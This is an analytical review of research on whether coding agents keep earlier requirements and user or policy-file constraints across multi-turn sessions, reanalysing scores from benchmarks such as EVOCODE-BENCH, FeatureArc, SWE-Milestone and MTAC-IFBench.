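In published accounts of their work, developers sometimes report that a coding assistant dropped a rule while rewriting a file. One had told the assistant to store currency as whole numbers and later found fractions in the data. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) collected eighteen accounts of people repairing AI output, then tested whether rewriting alone could cause the loss of a rule.

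The test has four turns. The user asks for a shopping-cart program, then requires all amounts of money to be whole numbers of cents. In the third turn, the user makes an unrelated request for a method that lists the three most expensive items. In the last turn, the user asks to see the complete program. Sato ran the test ten times with Claude Sonnet 5 and ten times with ChatGPT 5.5.

Of the twenty trials, two had faulty records, and in another the model failed to adopt the rule when first asked. In two more, the model said that the rule still held but did not show the program. In the remaining fifteen, the model kept the rule, even though in seven of them it rewrote the whole program while adding the new method. Sato then asked the model to make a broader change, renaming the class and reorganising its methods, and it kept the rule in all eight trials that could be judged.

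Fifteen successes are too few to rule out occasional losses. A model that dropped the rule in one trial out of ten would still keep it in fifteen straight trials about 21% of the time. Sato calculates that, assuming the trials are independent, the true loss rate could be as high as 18.1% for the narrow request and 31.2% for the broad one.

The conditions were also easy. The programs had 40 to 100 lines, the rule had its own message, and only one edit came between the rule and the final check. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sends an agent 100 change requests in a row, which produces programs of up to 6,000 lines. A model in Sato's test also didn't need to remember the rule, because the code it was editing already stored amounts in cents. The result suggests that rewriting a short program seldom destroys a rule that is plain from the code, but it provides little evidence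 about rules that can't be inferred from the code.

### Rules spread over many conversations

A rule for future code may not affect any code until the model writes something new. *From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of rule with a dataset called MemoryCode. A mentor talks to a new employee over as many as 100 conversations, mentioning company coding rules among other office matters. One rule is to begin every function name with "g_", and the mentor may later change it to "h_". At the end, the model has to write a function that follows the latest version, without a reminder that any rule applies.

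GPT-4o followed these simple rules about 90% of the time when given only the rule and the task. With histories of more than 15 conversations, its score fell to 30%. As histories approached 100 conversations, all five models scored around 10%. Even the longest history, at 63,000 tokens, fit into every model's input, so no text was lost.

Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that working out which rules apply was a bigger problem for the models than finding the rules among irrelevant talk. When they gave one model, Command R+, only the sequence of rules and changes, it did slightly better, but its score still fell steeply as the rules came from more conversations. Supplying only the most relevant conversations did not help. Scores were also lower on rules that had changed more often.

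That conclusion rests on 2024 models, and specifically on one of the weaker ones. Long histories also contained an average of 42 instructions, compared with five in short ones, so the difficulty may come from the number of rules as much as from the time that passed. Still, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports newer evidence that coding agents lose project conventions between working sessions and repeat known mistakes.

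### Forgetting or faulty integration

A model can break an earlier requirement because it no longer takes the requirement into account. It can also take the requirement into account but still write new code that doesn't fit with the old code. A reminder may help in the first case, but it won't help in the second, where the model can't apply a requirement it is already taking into account.

An earlier instruction can be lost when a long agent session outgrows the model's input limit and the harness has to shorten it. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes truncating or summarising earlier material as the main approaches. An instruction that remains in the input can also have less effect over time. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares prohibitions with required actions in long conversations that are not about coding. By turn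 25, the models prone to this problem followed a ban on bullet points less often than a requirement to include a five-digit incident number. Wen and colleagues found that agents kept to constraints in a project's policy file better over successive turns than to those in the user's messages.

In Ma and colleagues' sessions, GPT-4o lost 10.3 points in turn 2, probably because it failed to identify which inputs the new checks had to accept. Forgetting is a poor explanation for such early losses, since the original task was only one message back, its program had nine lines, and nothing had been cut from the conversation.

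The labels support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence, because they describe the faulty code and not how the model arrived at it. An over-strict check looks the same whether the model overlooked the original task or considered it and misjudged what it allowed. The recap is also weak evidence, because it summarises the changes from turn 2 onwards, while the tests cover the task given in turn 1. Its small effect therefore can't show that models remembered the original task. A better experiment would repeat the whole task, including any examples, before every edit.

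Feng and colleagues traced each of the 263 final failures in the newer agents' sessions to the earliest mistake that could explain it. Only 13 began with the agent leaving out something the user had stated, which is the category closest to forgetting, and another 13 began with a later change that broke earlier behaviour. More often, the agent had written working logic but not connected it to the part of the program the user would use (57 failures), or parts of the program handled shared data inconsistently (39). In three quarters of all the failures, the agent had skipped the relevant check of what the user would see or had tested a substitute, such as an internal helper function.

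Shen and colleagues report that weaker agents tend to miss requirements early, while stronger ones fail later through conflicts and regressions. Untidy code could also make integration harder as a project grows. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), where agents keep extending their own programs, code structure deteriorated in 77% of runs, and no agent passed every stage of any problem. Better prompts made the initial code cleaner but did not stop the decline. However, hard tasks could cause both the deterioration and the failures.

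Together, the studies suggest that when existing code already implements a requirement, faulty integration is the main reason later edits break it. Forgetting probably matters more for prohibitions and for rules about code the model hasn't written yet. To separate the two causes in a particular session, testers need a record of the agent's work as well as its final code. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses such records to distinguish constraints the agent never noticed from those it misunderstood, knowingly set aside or lost when the harness shortened the session. Testers could also ask the model to list the active requirements just before each edit. If the model lists a requirement correctly and then violates it, forgetting isn't the cause.

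## Agents working on their own code or on correct code

An agent that damages its program in one turn has to carry out the next request on damaged code. To measure the effect, researchers can give an agent the same request twice, once in the workspace it built and once in a reference workspace where the benchmark's creators completed all the earlier turns correctly. Zhan and colleagues made this comparison for short Python and Java tasks and found higher turn scores with correct earlier code. Shen and colleagues designed *EVOCODE-BENCH*, released in May 2026, around the same comparison, but their agents build whole programs.

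### Tasks, tests and scores

The benchmark has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 turns each, 227 in total. Each task runs in a single container, an isolated computing environment, so the files an agent writes, the packages it installs and the data formats it chooses carry over to later turns. In some tasks the agent starts with an almost empty project, and in others it adapts an old program.

Because 110 of the turns include a correction or a conflict, the creators often had to rewrite old tests as well as add new ones. Schmid's commentary on the benchmark, *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, describes a task in which the agent writes a tool for building software. In turn 1, the user wants independent parts of a build to continue when another part fails. In turn 5, the user wants the tool to start nothing new after a failure unless someone sets an option to keep going. The tests for the old behaviour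 have to change, while those for caching, sorting and imports stay. According to Schmid, the test scripts grow from about 900 lines in turn 1 to nearly 4,000 by turn 5.

Each turn also has a reference solution containing only that turn's changes. When these solutions were applied in order, the program passed its tests after every turn. Reviewers then traced each check to an active requirement and looked for ways to pass the checks without doing the work.

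Shen and colleagues report three scores:

| Score | Starting code | Attempts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | Reference workspace | One per turn | Share of turns passed |
| MT@4 | Agent's own workspace | Four per task | Share of a task's turns passed in any attempt, averaged over tasks |
| Comp | Agent's own workspace | Four per task | Share of tasks completed |

Suppose an agent attempts a ten-turn task four times and fails in turns 3, 6, 6 and 2. Each attempt ends at its first failure, and the longest ones passed five turns, so the task counts as 50% in MT@4 and as incomplete in Comp. For SR, the agent attempts each of the ten turns in a separate run that starts from correct code. It might pass seven of them, including some it never reached in its own workspace.

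### The data pipeline in full

In the longest of the published examples, the agent builds the command-line tool for tables of data described earlier. The user asks for a small change in turn 15, but by then the tool has to satisfy requirements from the whole session:

| Turn | Request | Reason it still matters in turn 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read, check and transform tables, always producing identical output from identical input | Every later command works on this data |
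| 3 | Correct two calculations and add a command that detects drift in the data | Later transformations must use the corrected calculations |
| 5 | Replace SHA-256 checksum files with BLAKE2b checksums in the manifest; add a record of where data came from | Later commands read the manifest and these records |
| 7 | Stop recording directory scans as input data; add a transformation for time series | The records must stay free of false inputs |
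| 10 | Replace one manifest field with two; add a command that compares manifests | The old field must not return |
| 12 | Correct the default way of scaling numbers; add rounding | Transformations must use the new default |
| 15 | Use SHA-256 instead of MD5 for rows in snapshots; add a transformation that writes a fixed label | The tests cover all of the above |

In turn 15, the user asks for SHA-256 again, having removed it from another part of the tool ten turns earlier. An agent that changes only the snapshot code can satisfy this request and still follow the earlier ones. Switching every checksum to SHA-256 would give correct snapshots but break the manifest. An agent can also fail turn 15 by changing the default from turn 12 or the data records from turn 7.

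In turn 10, for example, an agent in an SR run starts with a manifest that already contains correct BLAKE2b checksums, so it has to rename a field and write the comparison command. An agent working in its own workspace makes the same changes to the manifest code it wrote in turn 5. That code has passed every test so far, because a failure would have ended the attempt, but it may be tangled or contain faults the tests haven't exposed.

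### Results from both workspaces

Shen and colleagues tested 13 models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest MT@4, at 54.0%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 44.0%. No other model scored above 36.2%. Opus 4.7 completed 11 of the 26 tasks (42.3%), and GPT-5.5 completed 10 (38.5%). No model outside the top three completed more than six.

Scores from correct code were much higher. The table combines the published scores with an average for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which follows from the published average for the top three models:

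| Models | SR | MT@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, average | 75.6% | 53.2% |
| Lowest-scoring group, average | 33.1% | 8.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 7.9% | 17.3% |

For every model except MiMo-V2.5-Pro, SR was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than MT@4. Opus 4.6 ranked first on correct code but third in its own workspace. Its SR lead over the average of the other two models was about seven turns out of 227, so the three were nearly equal on that measure. Results also varied widely between tasks. Opus 4.7 had an MT@4 above 80% on several short tasks that began from scratch and below 30% on long ones that involved converting an old program.

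SR stayed between 52% and 57% from turn 3 to turn 8, while MT@4 kept falling. The gap grew from 33 points in turn 5 to 41 points in turn 8. SR uses the same cumulative tests as MT@4, so the steady SR means the later requests were not much harder for an agent that started from correct code.

MiMo passed only 18 of the 227 turns (7.9%) from correct code but had an MT@4 of 17.3%. The number of attempts is a simpler explanation than the one Shen and colleagues suggest, which is that SR rewards extending someone else's code while MT@4 rewards building one's own. An agent that passes 7.9% of turns on a single attempt would pass 28% with the best of four independent attempts. Shen and colleagues also note that 60% of MiMo's failures in its own workspace came in turn 1, but frequent failures in turn 1 should lower MT@4.

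#### Consistency over four attempts

Shen and colleagues also calculated the ratio of how often all four attempts were still passing to how often at least one was. It fell from 67% in turn 1 to 20% in turn 5, which they interpret as declining consistency.

A fall of this size can occur even if an agent is equally reliable throughout, because an attempt counts as passing a turn only if it also passed every earlier one. Suppose each attempt always has a 90% chance of passing the next turn. The chance that all four attempts pass turn 1 is 66%, and at least one almost certainly does, so the ratio is 66%. By turn 5, each attempt has a 59% chance of having passed all five turns. The chance that all four have done so is 12%, and the chance that at least one has is 97%, so the ratio is 13%.

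#### Missed requirements and regressions

A language model labelled the main cause of each failed turn, and the researchers reviewed all the labels. In each group of models (strong, middling and weak), 87 to 90% of failures were missed requirements, meaning the program lacked behaviour that the tests checked for.

Other causes appeared more often when the user changed an earlier request. Regressions made up 2.4% of failures on turns that only added something and 11.2% of failures on corrections. When a request conflicted with an earlier one, 14.9% of failures came from old behaviour the agent had left in place. The published percentages for conflicts are consistent with a total of 47 failures, so 14.9% would be seven cases.

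The labels contradict Schmid's conclusion that regressions are the main bottleneck and that agents rarely fail because they can't build a feature. Regressions' highest share of failures was 35%, or six of 17, and that was only for the strongest models in turn 2. Under fail-stop scoring, every active requirement has passed its tests by the end of the previous turn, so if an unchanged old test now fails, the latest edit has almost certainly broken something. Counting failed old and new tests separately would therefore show how common regressions are without relying on labels.

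The average MT@4 was 50.1% on the four tasks with a project document for lasting requirements and about 21% on the rest. Schmid takes this as evidence that agents do better if they maintain such a document, although the document was part of the task rather than something the better agents chose to write. Shen and colleagues consider four tasks too few to establish a cause, since these tasks may have been easier.

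### Failed turns that nobody ran

Shen and colleagues report that when agents started from correct code, they could pass 12,111 of the 21,234 turns (57.0%) they had failed in their own workspaces. This seems to show directly that the state of the workspace caused more than half of the failures.

That total of failed turns is too large to consist only of turns the agents attempted. Thirteen models making four attempts at 227 turns would complete 11,804 turns if no attempt ended early. The evaluation's logs contain 3,657 runs, including those resumed after a technical interruption, and each run stops at its first failure. At least 17,577 of the failed turns, or 83%, must therefore have come after a failure and never taken place.

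The 57.0% is thus mostly the success rate on turns that the agents never got to attempt in their own workspaces. It is close to SR for turns 3 to 8, as we would expect if these turns were about as difficult as the others. It provides little evidence beyond the SR scores.

The pattern over the session has the same weakness. The share of failed turns that agents could pass from correct code rose from 15.0% in turn 1 to 55.6% in turn 3, 59.0% in turn 7 and over 80% after turn 12. Shen and colleagues describe this as a growing penalty from the workspace. But the number of failed turns also rose, from 886 in turn 1 to 2,931 in turn 7, even though fewer runs got that far. The increase must come from turns that never ran but were counted as failures. In turn 1, both scores start from the same workspace, so the 15.0% measures how often an agent succeeds on another try for reasons unrelated to its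 earlier code.

The evaluation software saves a copy of the workspace after each turn, so researchers could run a more precise test. They could rerun each turn an agent failed, starting from the agent's own workspace just before the failure and from the reference workspace, several times from each. Any difference between the success rates would come from the workspace rather than luck.

### The effect of stopping at the first failure

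Besides starting from different code, SR and MT@4 use different averages and numbers of attempts, and only MT@4 stops at a failure.

The method of averaging makes little difference to MT@4. Across all 13 models, the published results by type of task imply a mean MT@4 of about 25%, and the pass rates by turn imply about 24% if every turn counts equally, as in SR. The number of attempts favours MT@4, so it can't be the reason MT@4 is lower than SR. Shen and colleagues make the same point, noting that MT@4 is higher than SR in turn 1, where only the number of attempts differs, and lower from turn 2 onwards.

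Stopping has a much larger effect, because SR gives an agent a new chance at every turn after a failure. The table shows what would happen if agents worked just as well on their own code as on correct code. It assumes nine turns per task, close to the benchmark's average, and a chance of passing each turn equal to SR:

| Models | SR | Expected credit, one attempt | Expected credit, best of four independent attempts | Actual MT@4 |
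|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 37% | 74% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, average | 75.6% | 32% | 67% | 53.2% |
| Lowest-scoring group, average | 33.1% | 5% | 15% | 8.4% |

Real attempts are not fully independent, so extra attempts help less than the fourth column assumes, and the expected score lies between the two columns. All the actual scores also lie between them, so the stopping rule alone could produce gaps of this size, even if the agents had no extra trouble building on their own code. But the calculation doesn't rule out such trouble, because it ignores differences between tasks, which would raise the expected scores.

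Many agents also failed before they had any earlier work to maintain. In 53.3% of cases, none of a model's four attempts passed turn 1. By turn 5, 78.7% of cases had no attempt left, and about two thirds of these had lost all four attempts at turn 1.

#### Arguments for and against stopping

Shen and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the first failure is clear to interpret, whereas earlier damage to the code can obscure the causes of later failures. They also considered replacing the failed code with the reference solution and letting the agent continue, but rejected this for the main score because the agent would get credit for building on work it hadn't done. They think benchmarks that aim to measure recovery should do so in a separate test.

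Schmid objects that the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent can recover from a broken state, and that an agent gets no credit for a turn with one regression, even if nearly all the checks pass. The user's messages are also scripted in advance and never correct the agent's misunderstandings. MT@4 does leave these things out, but how much the omission of recovery matters depends on how often agents repair their own mistakes.

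### Agents that continue after a failure

In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents continue with their own code whether or not it works. The 73 tasks come from the histories of real software projects, and each follows one feature as developers extended it, over 2 to 10 turns. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a run, then one that also waits for the run to finish, and then support for uploaded files. Hidden tests check every turn, but the agent never learns the results. After the last turn, further tests check the complete feature.

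| Models | First turn passed | Complete feature works |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% |
| All ten models | 62.7% | 28.5% |

Of the 525 runs with at least one failed turn, only 14 ended with a complete, working feature. Stopping each run at its first failure would therefore have missed very few completed tasks, but it would have missed the roughly 15% of later turns that passed.

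When agents worked on their own code, they passed the tests for the next request 70.2% of the time after a turn that passed, but only 22.6% of the time after a turn that failed. Hard tasks could explain some of this gap, because they cause failures in several turns. But when Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same turn of the same task, the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%, so differences between tasks explain only a small part. Stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous turn, which may explain some of the rest, but the gap appeared for each of the ten models.

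When every earlier turn had passed, pass rates in later turns ranged from 66.6% to 77.7%, with no downward trend, compared with 62.7% in turn 1. This is partly because stronger agents and easier tasks were more likely to get this far. Still, the agents had little difficulty building on their own correct code. Among runs whose final code had all the new behaviour, only 3.3% had broken something the project could do before.

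Most of the damage came from mistakes the agents did not detect. An earlier defect contributed to 72.9% of failed later turns, according to labels from three language models, which a researcher checked on a sample. In 94.9% of turns that followed a failure, the agent did not detect the earlier error. It detected the error in 50 cases and repaired it in 34. These may have been the most obvious errors, since the agents that Feng and colleagues tested fixed only 15.4% of failures even when the user reported them.

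The agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether their code was correct. In 713 cases, an agent that had failed one turn finished the next with its own tests passing, but the code passed the hidden tests for the new request in only 24.5% of those cases. An agent that misreads a requirement tends to repeat the misreading in its tests.

### The same requests without a stopping rule

*FeatureArc* has no runs that start later turns from correct code. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests both from the agent's own code and from correct code. Their 98 requests, called milestones, come from seven software projects. Some milestones depend on others, and the agent receives each one after submitting those it depends on, even if the submitted work is faulty.

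The score gives partial credit. Recall is the share of tests for new behaviour that the agent's code passes. Precision compares those successes with the old tests that the code now fails:

precision = (new tests passed + 1) ÷ (new tests passed + old tests broken + 1)

A milestone's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Models scored above 80% when each milestone started from correct code. When they continued from their own code, the best score was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

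No run stops early, so the stopping rule can't explain this gap. The score also gives partial credit, so one failed check doesn't cancel everything. But failing even a small share of the old tests can lower the score sharply. An average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for old behaviour. If an agent passes all 17 and breaks 100 of the others, its precision is 15% and its score is 26%, although 98% of the old tests still pass. In a continuing workspace, a single unrepaired mistake can lower the scores of many later milestones this way. The fall from 80% to 38% therefore measures both how long damage lasts and how much worse the agents became at carrying out new requests.

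This also helps explain why the two studies describe regressions differently. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents keep adding working features but fail to stop regressions from building up. The researchers track every broken test through the rest of the project, so one early fault appears repeatedly. *FeatureArc* examines only runs in which the new behaviour works and checks whether the final code has broken anything older. A few lasting faults could produce the results of both studies.

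In *MT-Web2Code*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with web pages, grading how closely each repair matched the original instead of using pass-or-fail tests. They damaged each of 102 finished pages in five steps, and the agent had to undo the steps in reverse order. Because every step removed or altered something known, each turn has exactly one correct page.

In 53 of the tasks, the agent restores a missing section of the page from a picture, one section per turn. In the other 49, it repairs three small faults per turn, such as a wrong colour or margin, without seeing the original. The area that needs repair counts for 80% of the score and the rest of the page for 20%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on missing sections, at 65.5%, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored highest on small faults, at 83.5%.

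Li and colleagues then ran the turns separately, each from the correct page. They report this comparison only for Kimi K2.6, which did about equally well in every turn when it started from correct pages. When it continued from its own pages, its scores dropped as the session went on. The requests, scoring and model were the same in both versions, and no session ended early, so this is a cleaner comparison than SR against MT@4.

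The scoring still counts some mistakes more than once. A menu that the agent restores badly in the first turn counts as part of the rest of the page in the second turn, so it lowers the second score even if the second repair is perfect. This can account for at most 20 points of any gap, because the rest of the page makes up 20% of the score. Comparing only the repaired areas would show whether a flawed page also makes the next repair worse.

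## Checklists of constraints in agent sessions

Wen and colleagues built *MTAC-IFBench*, released in September 2026, to measure whether agents follow instructions about how to work, such as backing up a file before changing it or running the checks the user asked for. Tests of the finished program can't detect this. The benchmark has 100 sessions, averaging 7.04 turns, in which an agent builds a software project such as a web page or a data analysis tool. The user asks for features and also sets constraints on how the agent should work, and the benchmark scores the two separately.

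Gemini 3.1 Pro expanded single-prompt tasks into sessions of 5 to 10 turns, and Seed 2.0 Pro worked constraints into them. Seventeen students then rejected unclear or contradictory sessions and corrected the checklists. The constraints fall into six categories:

| Category | Covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Words, tone and format | Every code file must contain "TODO" |
| Language | Human languages and text encoding | All code comments must be in Chinese |
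| Quantity | Exact numbers, ranges and limits | Every code file must have exactly four comment lines |
| Style | Layout, naming and programming approach | Function names must be in snake case, like `remove_chars` |
| Environment | Files, paths and records | Back up a file before each change to it |
| Workflow | Tools, order of steps and testing | Run the code checker ESLint and fix every error |

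Some constraints come from the user's messages and others from a repository policy file (usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md), which holds a project's standing instructions for agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) cites estimates that range from 5% of mature repositories having such a file to 21.7% of those where developers already use agents.

Scripts check the constraints that a program can verify, such as the number of comment lines. A judge agent checks the rest by opening the project, running commands and reading the log of the tested agent's actions. Both methods agreed with human reviewers on about 92% of a sample of 400 constraint checks, although strict scores magnify even rare errors.

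### Constraints that stay on the list

The policy file contributes up to eight constraints, which never change. In each turn, the user may add or replace at most two others, which apply for the rest of the session unless the user replaces them. For example, if the policy file has eight constraints and the user adds two in turn 1, the checklist has 10 items. If the user then adds one in turn 2 and replaces one from turn 1, the checklist has 11 items and no longer includes the replaced constraint.

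Each turn's checklist therefore contains all the active constraints, not only the newest ones. This explains the benchmark's figure of 91.33 constraints per session. A seven-turn session can introduce only about 22 different constraints, so the figure must count each constraint once for every turn it stays active. Dividing 91.33 by 7.04 turns per session gives the published average of 12.97 constraints per turn.

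Wen and colleagues calculate two scores for constraints after every turn and two for functions at the end of the session:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CSR | Share of the constraints on a turn's checklist that the agent satisfied |
| C-ISR | Share of turns in which the agent satisfied the whole checklist |
| FSR | Share of the required functions that work in the final project |
| F-ISR | Share of final projects in which every required function works |

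For constraints, CSR is a cumulative fraction and C-ISR is a strict cumulative score. C-ISR doesn't measure whole-session success because it is strict only within a single turn. A session gets credit for each turn in which the agent complied fully, even if the agent broke several rules in the next turn. Rules about conduct apply afresh each turn, so an agent that skipped a backup in turn 3 can still satisfy the backup rule in turn 4. But scripts check the rules about code against the whole project, so a badly named function from turn 2 can still cause the agent to fail the naming rule in turn 6.

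### Compliance as the checklist grows

Eleven models worked in the Claude Code harness. Three of them had these results, in percent:

| Turns | GLM-5.2: CSR | C-ISR | Claude Opus 4.6: CSR | C-ISR | Gemini 3.1 Pro: CSR | C-ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 85.8 | 27.6 | 82.4 | 19.0 | 81.6 | 28.1 |
| 3–4 | 80.8 | 9.7 | 79.1 | 6.5 | 74.9 | 9.1 |
| 5–6 | 77.9 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 3.5 | 67.7 | 2.4 |
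| 7–8 | 78.0 | 5.8 | 76.4 | 3.3 | 61.7 | 0.0 |
| 9–10 | 76.1 | 2.6 | 76.2 | 2.3 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| All turns | 80.4 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 8.7 | 71.0 | 11.1 |

GLM-5.2 had the highest average on both scores. Several of the researchers work at Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models. Gemini satisfied fewer constraints than Claude but had more fully compliant turns, most of them in turns 1 and 2.

The figures for late turns are based on very little data. Claude's percentages imply 200 turns in each of the first two rows, then 170, 91 and 43. Its C-ISR therefore fell from 38 out of 200 turns to 1 out of 43, and one more success would have doubled the last figure.

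In the same counts, Claude complied fully in only 10 turns from turn 5 onwards. Every session ends in turn 5 or later, so at most 10 of the 100 sessions can have finished with every constraint satisfied, whether or not the program worked.

C-ISR can fall even if an agent isn't getting worse, because the checklist also gets longer. The published averages are consistent with lists of about 10 constraints in turns 1 and 2 and about 18 in turns 9 and 10. If a model had an 82.4% chance of satisfying each constraint in every turn, independently of the others, it would satisfy all 10 constraints in 14% of turns and all 18 in 3%. Longer lists could therefore account for most of Claude's drop.

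CSR doesn't depend on the length of the list in this way. Claude's CSR fell by 6 percentage points and Gemini's by 23, so Gemini's decline is much harder to attribute to the scoring. But CSR is still hard to interpret, because a rule about every function has more chances to fail as the project grows, and only the longer sessions, which may involve more complex projects, reach the last rows of the table.

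#### Violations that occur together

GLM-5.2's C-ISR was 12.7%, about twice the 6% expected if it missed constraints independently (0.804^12.97). That estimate exaggerates the difference because it uses the average CSR and average list length, while short lists are much easier to complete and GLM-5.2 also had its highest CSR when lists were short. Calculating each pair of turns separately, with estimated list lengths, raises the expected C-ISR to about 9%. The misses are probably still clustered in certain turns, but less than the first estimate suggests. GLM-5.2 missed about 2.5 constraints per turn on average, or 2.9 in the turns where it missed any.

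The clustering of failures is much clearer in *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 217 tasks, most with only one user message and each with about 33 checks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.6% of the checks overall and passed every check on 28.1% of tasks. If failures were independent, it would have passed every check on less than 1% of tasks. A low strict score on a long list can therefore still be much higher than the average pass rate would predict under independence.

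### Following the process and finishing the program

Most models were more likely to deliver a fully working program than to satisfy every constraint in a turn. The results for six of them were:

| Model | CSR | FSR | C-ISR | F-ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 90.2% | 8.7% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.5% | 83.0% | 8.9% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.7% | 79.2% | 6.4% | 26.0% |
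| Kimi K2.6 | 73.2% | 75.2% | 7.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 66.5% | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68.8% | 66.5% | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that it is harder to satisfy every process constraint than every functional requirement, but the individual constraints aren't necessarily harder. Gemini and Qwen satisfied a larger share of constraints than of functions, yet their F-ISR was higher than their C-ISR, even though a project has about 16 functions to check. Functions probably fail together more often than constraints do. If a page doesn't load, every feature on it fails, and 10% of Gemini's projects didn't run at all.

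The choice of constraints also widens the gap. Wen and colleagues instructed Seed 2.0 Pro to pick constraints that an agent would probably break if nobody mentioned them. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Harness-IF* by running tasks without a rule to see what agents do by default. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that opposed the default behaviour than on rules in general.

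Agents also break real projects' rules while writing working code. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 automatically checked rules. One rule limits the first line of a commit message, the note that accompanies a saved change, to 71 characters. Four models attempted 500 real software problems in two harnesses. They solved more than 80% of the problems on average but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

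About half of these violations happened before the agent packaged its final work, for example when it ran the tests in the wrong way, so someone who reviewed only the submitted code would have missed them. Part of the problem was that agents searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs, even though they were told where the documents were and instructed to read them. Putting the rules into one local file raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points on average, so most of the violations must have had other causes. The exact rates depend on checks that a language model wrote, and human reviewers rejected about one in eight of the checks they sampled.

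### Policy files and chat instructions

In *MTAC-IFBench*, compliance declined more slowly for constraints in policy files than for those in the user's messages, but the two sets of constraints may differ in difficulty. Wen and colleagues therefore moved the policy file's constraints to other places in 30 of the sessions. Agents usually complied best when the constraints were in the file. Compliance was about the same whether the constraints were in the user's first message or in the system prompt, the opening instructions that the harness gives a model.

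Part of this advantage may come from how a harness shortens long conversations. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code replaces a long conversation with a summary and then reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md file. A rule from the chat remains only if the summary includes it. But the system prompt isn't part of the conversation that gets summarized, so summarizing can't explain why agents did better with the policy file than with the system prompt. Many of the sessions may also have been too short to need a summary.

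Replaced constraints were harder for agents to follow than new ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the old version interferes because it remains in the conversation after the user withdraws it. The agent may also have to revise code it wrote under the old rule. For example, if the user switches from snake case to another naming style, every existing function needs a new name.

These results don't show whether models follow the user or the policy file when the two conflict, because the users in *MTAC-IFBench* never contradict the file. Ding and colleagues tested such conflicts in 32 *OctoBench* tasks and found that models followed the user over the project document in 67 to 96% of cases. Huang and colleagues tested four pairs of conflicting rules in *Harness-IF* and found that user messages, project files and system prompts tied for the highest average priority, ahead of descriptions of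 tools and skills. Both sets of conflicts are small, so the content of the rules may account for the difference between the results.

#### Wording and length

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a rule that every new or changed function must begin with a certain comment. Compliance didn't detectably depend on whether the policy file had 25 or 500 lines, where the rule appeared in it, how many policy files there were, or whether a second file contradicted the rule.

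The amount of code did seem to matter. With each additional function the agent wrote in a session, the odds that it added the comment fell by about 5.6% on average. The decline was uneven and appeared in only two of the three tasks with many functions. McMillan noticed it during the analysis and had not set out to test it.

Wording had a larger effect on a similar rule. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one of four versions to the policy files of 86 Python tasks. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment:

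| Version of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the comment to every function you add or change | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| If you add or change a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Never add or change a function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% |

All four versions express the same requirement, but Sonnet's rate ranged from 17.3% to 71.6%. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence for each style, so a different prohibition might have worked better. Their scoring also makes lapses look more common than they are. An agent that includes the comment in 98% of functions would comply fully in only 72% of sessions with 16 functions. Many constraints in *MTAC-IFBench* have the same problem, because they cover every file or function and fail after one exception.

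A policy file is also only advice to the model. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a developer needs a hook, which is a script that the harness runs before the agent uses a tool.

### The same models in another harness

Wen and colleagues repeated the sessions with eight of the models in OpenCode, another coding harness. Five of them had these results:

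| Model | Claude Code: CSR | Claude Code: C-ISR | OpenCode: CSR | OpenCode: C-ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 80.4% | 12.7% | 76.8% | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.5% | 8.9% | 74.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.7% | 6.4% | 72.2% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.0% | 3.4% | 63.7% | 1.1% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 66.9% | 2.6% | 67.2% | 4.3% |

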